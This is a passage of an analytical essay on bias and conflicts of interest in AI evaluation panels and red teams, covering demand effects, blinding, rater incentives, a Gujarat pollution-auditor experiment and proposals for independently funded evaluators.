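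*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a researcher who was trying to cheat could distort results by using the strong messages to push the two sides of each comparison in opposite directions. The participants were 236 students and about 1,500 online workers. The messages moved people's choices by roughly 0.1 standard deviations in each direction and never erased or reversed a real difference. But where there was no real difference, they created a statistically significant one in the two large online samples.

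That exception matters for AI panels because organizers often compare chatbots that are almost equally good. In a vote between two equal chatbots, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations would raise one chatbot's share from 50% to 55%. With 100 independent votes, that result could easily be luck, but a larger panel would make the same bias look like a clear win. With 1,600 votes, 55% would be four standard errors from a tie.

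The effect of such cues also varies widely. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved people toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but a new result would probably fall anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 toward it. Because even the direction of a demand effect is uncertain, an organizer can't correct for it by subtracting a typical amount.

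### Which experiments a panel resembles

Demand effects can be large in a laboratory and small in a survey because a live experimenter can give clues through tone, posture and the timing of a nod. Participants can respond to these clues without working out the hypothesis, and an online survey removes them. Mummolo and Peterson note that theorists had long considered demand effects least likely in automated studies. Even the students in Winichakul and colleagues' study took part online with recorded instructions, so its reassuring results don't cover a facilitator in the room.

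Evidence from in-person studies is mixed. De Quidt and colleagues mention a study in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away in an economic game. They also mention a laboratory experiment in which an actor tried to influence participants through the delivery of the instructions, but failed.

Anonymous visitors who vote on a website are most like survey participants, and organizers probably needn't worry much about their wish to please. Experts are a harder case. GDPval's graders had to work too carefully for inattention to protect them, and unlike most survey participants, they had a professional relationship with the organizer. A red team that works with a facilitator for two days is most like the participants in the old laboratory studies, where the evidence is most disputed and the possible effects are largest.

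de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem in economics. Good design there already includes hiding the hypothesis and keeping participants anonymous. Their conclusion is therefore a reason to take such precautions on AI panels, rather than a reason to think that panels without them are safe.

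### What AI organizers already hide

Several large AI evaluations have hidden the models' names from the people judging or attacking them. GDPval's graders didn't know whose work they were ranking, but the OpenAI employees who had produced the AI systems' work knew, much like the technician in Larch's session.

Chatbot Arena's voters don't see the models' names either, and no facilitator talks to them, so nobody can pass on an expectation in person. This protects individual votes fairly well, but it doesn't stop a company from testing many private variants and publishing the best. It also depends on voters not being able to identify the models. A voter can ask a chatbot who made it, and an employee who knows their company's model well might recognize it and vote for it. The organizer can discard conversations in which a model names its maker, but it can't detect when a voter recognizes a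 model without saying so.

Gray Swan sensibly threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify its code-named models, but in doing so it acknowledged that the code names might not be enough. It was asking participants not to use knowledge they could get, which is closer to JAD's approach than to blinding.

All three cases mainly concern the people who vote, grade or attack. If an organizer also has staff who answer questions or rule on appeals, its report should state what they knew. Psychologists have often left this out. Klein and colleagues examined 346 experiments in two leading journals and often couldn't tell whether the researchers had used a double-blind procedure.

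### What blinding leaves in place

Organizers can test whether raters recognize the models by asking them afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If the pharmacists correctly pick out Larch's answers 50% of the time, the blinding worked. A 70% success rate is what would result if they recognized 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest (40% + half of 60%). A bias that gave Larch ten extra points in an open session might then still give it about four. The test is less reliable when one chatbot is clearly better, because raters may assume that the better answer is the sponsor's.

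Style can also influence people who don't know which model they are reading. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same kinds of request either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers measured this against their own careful reading of a subset of answers, which they acknowledge was not strictly unbiased. The models are old, but the human readers were the ones who missed the errors, and newer models can write at least as assertively.

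*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train AI systems. When only one of two answers contained a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Some of those answers were probably better in other ways, and a list can help readers. But a developer who knows about this preference can format its chatbot's answers accordingly and do well even in a perfectly blind test. Checking the facts separately from the overall preference would help more here than hiding another name.

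Blinding is also much weaker when a panel rates only one chatbot. If the pharmacists know that Larch is paying and hopes for a low failure rate, they can be lenient with every answer. The organizer can mix in unlabeled answers from other chatbots, so that leniency no longer helps Larch in particular. The organizer can also add answers with known errors. Raters who pass most of those are too lenient or inattentive.

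Red-teamers often need to know more about a system than raters do, as in the example of the shop's missing login check, but they usually don't need to know which company built the underlying model. Hiding the name would still put red-teamers who specialize in one company's models at a disadvantage, and real attackers will often know what they are attacking. An organizer that wants to find as many faults as possible should probably reveal the name, while one that wants to rank models should hide it.

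Finally, a double-blind panel can still answer a slanted question. If Larch's chatbot adds four warnings to every answer, Larch could win by asking which answer is "more careful", even if nobody knows whose answer is whose. Rosenthal described a version of this problem long before online panels existed. He imagined replacing experimenters with computers, but warned that somebody would still have to program the computer "and thereby influence the output" (quoted in Klein and colleagues).

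### A worked example with invented numbers

If an organizer can't hide the models' identities, perhaps because the models are too easy to recognize, it can use de Quidt and colleagues' method to estimate how much a wish to please could have changed the result.

Suppose Larch has a large group of online raters mark chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Each rater sees answers from only one company's chatbot and can see which company it is. The organizer randomly assigns raters to three groups. One group gets no message, one is told that the organizer expects people who see these instructions to mark fewer answers unsafe than they normally would, and one is told that it expects them to mark more. All the figures here are invented.

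| Answers marked unsafe | "Fewer" message | No message | "More" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's chatbot | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Rival's chatbot | 16% | 18% | 20% |

Without a message, Larch's chatbot looks safer by six points. But raters may have been kind to Larch or hard on its rival. The method assumes that the rate raters would report with no wish to please lies somewhere between the rates under the two messages. That is 10% to 15% for Larch and 16% to 20% for the rival. The true gap could then be as small as one point or as large as ten:

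smallest gap = 16% − 15% = 1 point

largest gap = 20% − 10% = 10 points

In the worst case, Larch leads by only one point. With 1,000 independent judgments in each group, that lead would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the organizer couldn't rule out a tie. It would take about 10,000 judgments per group to make the lead statistically significant. The strong "do us a favor" messages would produce wider ranges, and the result would probably be inconclusive. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak messages are enough for most purposes.

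The method assumes that few raters do the opposite of what the organizer says it expects. The organizer can partly check this, and in the table the figures without a message do fall between the other two. The method also assumes that the messages influence raters more than any hint they already had, which is much harder to check. If raters hope Larch will hire them again, one sentence may not outweigh that. All three groups might then report too little, and Larch's true rate might be 20%, outside the range of 10% to 15%. The method is therefore safer with anonymous raters than with experts who know the client.

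A similar experiment could compare blinding with a request for neutrality. The organizer would tell all the raters which company was paying, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would see the chatbots' names, the second would see them but be asked to ignore them, and the third would not see them. If Larch won 58% of votes in the first group, 56% in the second and 51% in the third (also invented), asking for neutrality would have removed two points of the seven-point advantage Larch got from showing the names. Some of that advantage might reflect a deserved reputation rather than a wish to please Larch, but a panel that is supposed to judge the answers should exclude the effect of reputation too.

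To test facilitators in the same way, the organizer would hide the names from every panelist, randomly decide which facilitators knew them, and run many panels. Until somebody does this, it is better to hide the names from facilitators whenever they can do their job without knowing them, and to ask for neutrality as well. Hiding the names takes little effort, and it works even when a facilitator is biased without realizing it.

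## What panelists are rewarded for and who chooses them

Neither a neutral facilitator nor blinding removes a panelist's hope of future work. A pharmacist who rates only one company's chatbot and wants that company to hire them again has a reason to score every answer leniently.

Most panelists will never depend on the chatbot they test, so other rewards matter more to them than to JAD users, who had to use the system they specified.

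| Panelist | What brings the next reward | Likely effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | The client's approval of finished work | Agreement with the answer the client seems to expect |
| Prize competitor | Each finding that the judges accept | Many shallow findings |
| Invited expert | Early access to new models and repeat work | Leniency |
| Employee | The goodwill of managers who want to launch | Leniency about faults that would delay the launch |
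| Outside firm | The next contract | Leniency, and agreement with the client about which risks matter |

### From crowdworkers to consultants

Clients on many crowdwork sites can reject finished work and refuse to pay for it. If a rater thinks an answer is dangerous but suspects that the client's answer key lists it as safe, the rater is more likely to be paid for marking it safe. A strict key would instead make raters too harsh. Mummolo and Peterson found that even a 25-cent bonus can matter.

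Prizes discourage leniency but can reward the wrong kind of effort. Suppose a contest pays 100 for each accepted finding and a competitor has ten hours. Rewording a known attack takes half an hour and works 60% of the time, so ten hours of rewording earn about 1,200 (20 × 0.6 × 100). Searching for a new kind of fault takes all ten hours and works half the time, so it earns 50 on average. The organizer would have to pay 2,400 for a new kind of fault for the search to earn as much on average as rewording. Otherwise the company gets a long list of similar failures, and a more serious one may stay hidden.

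Experts often work for something other than money. Gillespie and colleagues list the usual compensation as "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights". API credits are prepaid use of a company's models. A researcher whose next project depends on these credits could lose them by writing a harsh report.

Employees usually have secure jobs, but they work alongside people whose product they may delay. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including product managers responsible for it. Of the 15 included in the breakdown by employer, six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked at independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia inside organizations made red-teaming less effective.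 Some red-teamers had little standing, and subtle risks to vulnerable users were discovered only after release.

The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. A newcomer is badly placed to tell a product manager that a launch should wait. But the interviews don't measure how many faults went unreported as a result, and the researchers found some participants through other participants, who may have had similar complaints. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, which might ease the pressure because fixing a fault early is less likely to delay a launch.

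Outside firms don't answer to a product manager, but they need clients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. An AI developer can shop around in the same way. A firm that wants the developer's business can, without lying, choose easier tests or describe a serious fault in mild language.

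### A harsh report that costs 1,200

Suppose a company pays an expert 1,000 for a job and may offer four more at the same fee. After a mild report, the expert has a 0.8 chance of getting each of the later jobs. After a harsh one, the chance falls to 0.5. On average, the harsh report costs the expert:

4 × 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1,200

This is more than the fee for the current job. Neither JAD's rules on who may speak nor a rule about where observers sit would change any number in the calculation. A flat fee doesn't help either, because the expert earns 1,000 for the current job regardless of what they report. The calculation holds even if the company never punishes anyone for a harsh report, as long as the expert believes it might.

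Checking the expert's work helps less than one might expect. Suppose the system really is unsafe, and an outsider repeats one job in five and always recognizes a falsely mild report. An expert whom the outsider catches loses the fee and all later work. The expert's average income would then be:

honest, harsh report: 1,000 + 4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 3,000

falsely mild report: 0.8 × (1,000 + 4 × 0.8 × 1,000) = 3,360

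The false report still pays better, and the outsider would have to check about 29% of jobs to remove the advantage. If an independent body assigned the later jobs, so that the chance of getting them stayed at 0.8 after a harsh report, the honest expert would earn 4,200 on average, and checking one job in five would be more than enough.

Many experts would write the harsh report anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, so the calculation shows how strong the temptation is but doesn't estimate how many people give in to it.

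### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested independent assignment and checks together. Since 1996, the state had required many factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to bar auditors who filed false reports.

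These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

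- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer paid.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

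Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit for airborne particles | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just below the same limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than the repeats did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

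"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. This range suits invented readings because they show compliance without being low enough to raise suspicion. The last row shows that the new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, probably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

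Duflo and colleagues compared how the same audit firms reported under both systems, using nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, auditors reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An AI company that picks experts of good character may therefore gain less than it hopes if those experts still depend on it for work.

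The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor despite the checks.

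There is weak evidence that paying for accuracy helped. When the accuracy payments began, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the payments began at the same time for all the plants in the new system, so something else that happened then could have caused the rise. Auditors were also already reporting more candidly under the new system in the first year, before they earned anything extra for accuracy.

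### From smokestacks to chatbots

Gujarat's auditors are a fairly good comparison for outside firms that evaluate AI, since both depend on the businesses they inspect, but a poor one for crowdworkers who rate unlabeled answers for a flat fee. Gujarat's old system also had a lot to improve. AI evaluators probably invent far fewer results than Gujarat's auditors did, so the same reforms would probably change their findings less.

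Repeating a measurement is easy on a rating panel. A second group of physicians could rate a random 20% of the answers without seeing the first group's ratings. On a red team, repeating the reported attacks would catch people who exaggerated, but not people who kept quiet about a fault. To catch leniency, the organizer would have to get a second team to attack the same system, or plant a few known faults and see whether the first team reported them.

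Paying for accuracy is riskier. A second laboratory can measure how much dust comes out of a chimney, and a pharmacist can look up a maximum dose, but reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is offensive. A bonus for matching other raters would encourage people to guess the majority view. If only three pharmacists on a panel of ten objected to a dangerous dose, they could lose the bonus even though they were right. Organizers should therefore pay for accuracy only on questions whose answers experts can verify.

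An organizer could test whether the prospect of repeat work affects ratings by randomly telling half the raters that the developer will read their ratings and choose the next panel, and the other half that a lottery will choose it. Both statements would have to be true. If the first group marked fewer answers unsafe, the organizer would know that hopes of future work had influenced the ratings. In a live session, the organizer could also vary whether the developer's staff watch in silence, and learn whether their presence or the prospect of repeat work affects ratings more.

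### Choosing lenient people

Choosing who joins can change a panel's result even when the panelists have nothing to gain. Suppose a company knows from a trial run how strictly 40 physicians judge its chatbot. On average they call 12% of its answers unsafe, with a standard deviation of four percentage points between physicians. If the company invites the ten most lenient, the panel will report a failure rate of about 7%, even if every physician is honest, receives a flat fee and never works for the company again.

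A company that admits only raters who pass a quiz, and grades the quiz against its own staff's opinions, will tend to admit people who agree with its staff, even if it doesn't intend to. The organizer can reduce this problem by publishing the qualifications and having an outsider draw names at random from everyone who meets them. The organizer should also report how many people it dropped during selection and why.

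Developers can choose when to hold an evaluation as well as who takes part. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer with full discretion over reviews may be more willing to commission one when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule would prevent this but would also give the developer time to prepare.

The choice of panelists can also restore some of the motive that JAD users had. A hospital that plans to buy a chatbot could put its own nurses on the panel, since they would have to deal with the chatbot's mistakes. Some might judge it too harshly for fear that it would replace them, but they would have little reason to please its developer. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want evaluations to serve the organizations that use AI and the people it affects, not just the companies that build it. They cite a proposal by coauthor Gabriella Waters for red teams that include people with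 disabilities and test systems in homes and workplaces.

### Who should hire the evaluators

Current proposals mostly concern professional evaluators rather than ordinary raters. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time to do the work, and that they control its scope, its methods and how they present the results. Kalkar and colleagues report that the standard excludes anyone who directly owns shares in the company or has an immediate family member who does.

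The Forum has since endorsed putting evaluators inside AI companies, on certain conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include no payment that depends on the findings and no significant commercial ties to the developer. If the hope of future work doesn't count as a commercial tie, an evaluator could meet every condition and still lose 1,200 by writing a harsh report.

Brundage and colleagues would go further. They want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor with easier ones, and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditing in either direction. They also want an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. These measures are sensible, but Gujarat's old system had certification, a limit on repeat audits and penalties for false reports, and its auditors still misreported on a large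 scale. The results there are a reason to give more priority to changing who hires and pays the auditor, which Brundage and colleagues leave for further study.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or was unqualified, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, and wouldn't need to see the findings.

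Their evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. The second part of this rule would forbid prizes like Gray Swan's. That seems right when the purpose is to measure how safe a system is, because paying people to find failures can make the system look worse than it is. The ban would be too strict for a contest meant to find as many faults as possible before attackers do.

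The plan's checks may be its weakest part. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, but the fund would pay for repeat tests only when there was a specific concern. Gujarat's false readings looked orderly in the written records, and the researchers exposed them by measuring the same chimneys again. The fund should probably also repeat some tests at random.

Most of the bodies in this plan also don't exist yet. All four of its authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so their field would gain from a compulsory fund. That is a reason to examine the costs carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument for separating payment from selection.

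A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. Pooling would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but developers could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for more when that money runs out.

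Lawmakers have so far left this choice largely to the companies. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have an annual audit by someone financially independent of them, but the developers will hire the auditor. A law California passed in September 2026 lets the state officially recognize evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one.

### Access as a form of pay

An independent fund can pay the fee, but it can't provide early access to an unreleased model. Suppose an academic accepts no money and plans two papers on a company's next system. If the academic might lose early access after a harsh report, the pressure is much the same as in the 1,000 fee example. Adan and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize future access.

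A paper on 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa criticizes AEF-1 for setting conditions for evaluations by people who already have access, but not for how people get or keep that access. The paper separates control over the design of the tests from control over what the tests run on, such as computing power, funding and the models themselves. Projects that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. This follows largely from the paper's definitions, which count being able to criticize a system without risking one's access as part of independence. The distinction is still useful, since an evaluator can write every question and depend entirely on the developer to run the test.

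Work was divided in a similar way in joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the main testing. Kenya may have been happy with this arrangement, but it would have found it harder to repeat a test whose result it doubted.

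Evaluators inside AI companies would have much better access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading labs (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

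These commitments don't settle who chooses the evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic followed its promise by arranging for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic has also promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves open who decides what is enough.

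Evaluators who work in a company's office for months also get to know its staff, which makes it harder to criticize them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation requires new people to keep learning the company's systems, so outside review may be better when evaluators are scarce. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope.

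To stop developers from using access as a reward or punishment, Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators list what they need before testing starts. An oversight body would decide whether the requests were reasonable, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If information was still missing, the evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information that might have made it fail.

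Most rating panels don't need such an elaborate arrangement. If a chatbot is already on sale, an outside organizer can open an ordinary account, collect its answers and show them to raters without asking the developer for anything. The developer's permission matters mainly for testing unreleased models or the developer's internal systems.

### The small pool of experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small group whose members share social circles with AI companies' employees and often think alike about risk. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI developer would be impractical and probably undesirable.

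This objection is serious for people who examine how a company trains or monitors its models, but much weaker for ordinary rating panels. OpenAI found 262 physicians for HealthBench, and an independent organizer could find some too.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer can also work with a small pool of firms. Only 18 audit firms worked under Gujarat's new system in its first year. If three qualified firms evaluated AI systems and an administrator divided the work evenly, each could expect a third of it regardless of what it reported. If only one firm were qualified, the administrator would have no choice, and checks on that firm's work would matter more.

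Being scarce can protect experts, because a developer can't easily replace them. In the example of the 1,000 fee, a harsh report might lower the chance of later work only from 0.8 to 0.7, which would cut the expected loss from 1,200 to 400. But there are few leading AI companies, so an evaluator who offends one may lose a large share of the market.

An organizer can often use people with conflicts of interest without letting them decide the result. A former employee of the developer might know where its safeguards are weakest and help a red team find faults, while people without such ties judge how serious the faults are. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditing organizations form partnerships or subcontract when they lack expertise. Doing so would make it easier to divide the work this way.

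Kalkar and colleagues would also expand the pool of evaluators by spending part of their fund on training and on helping new evaluators enter the field. They would test evaluators' skills, where possible with test cases hidden in their normal work, an idea they take from forensic laboratories. Such tests could also reveal biases that rules about money don't address, such as a strong belief that AI is very dangerous or that the dangers are exaggerated. An evaluator who repeatedly missed planted faults or reported faults in sound systems would need more training or different work, whatever the cause.
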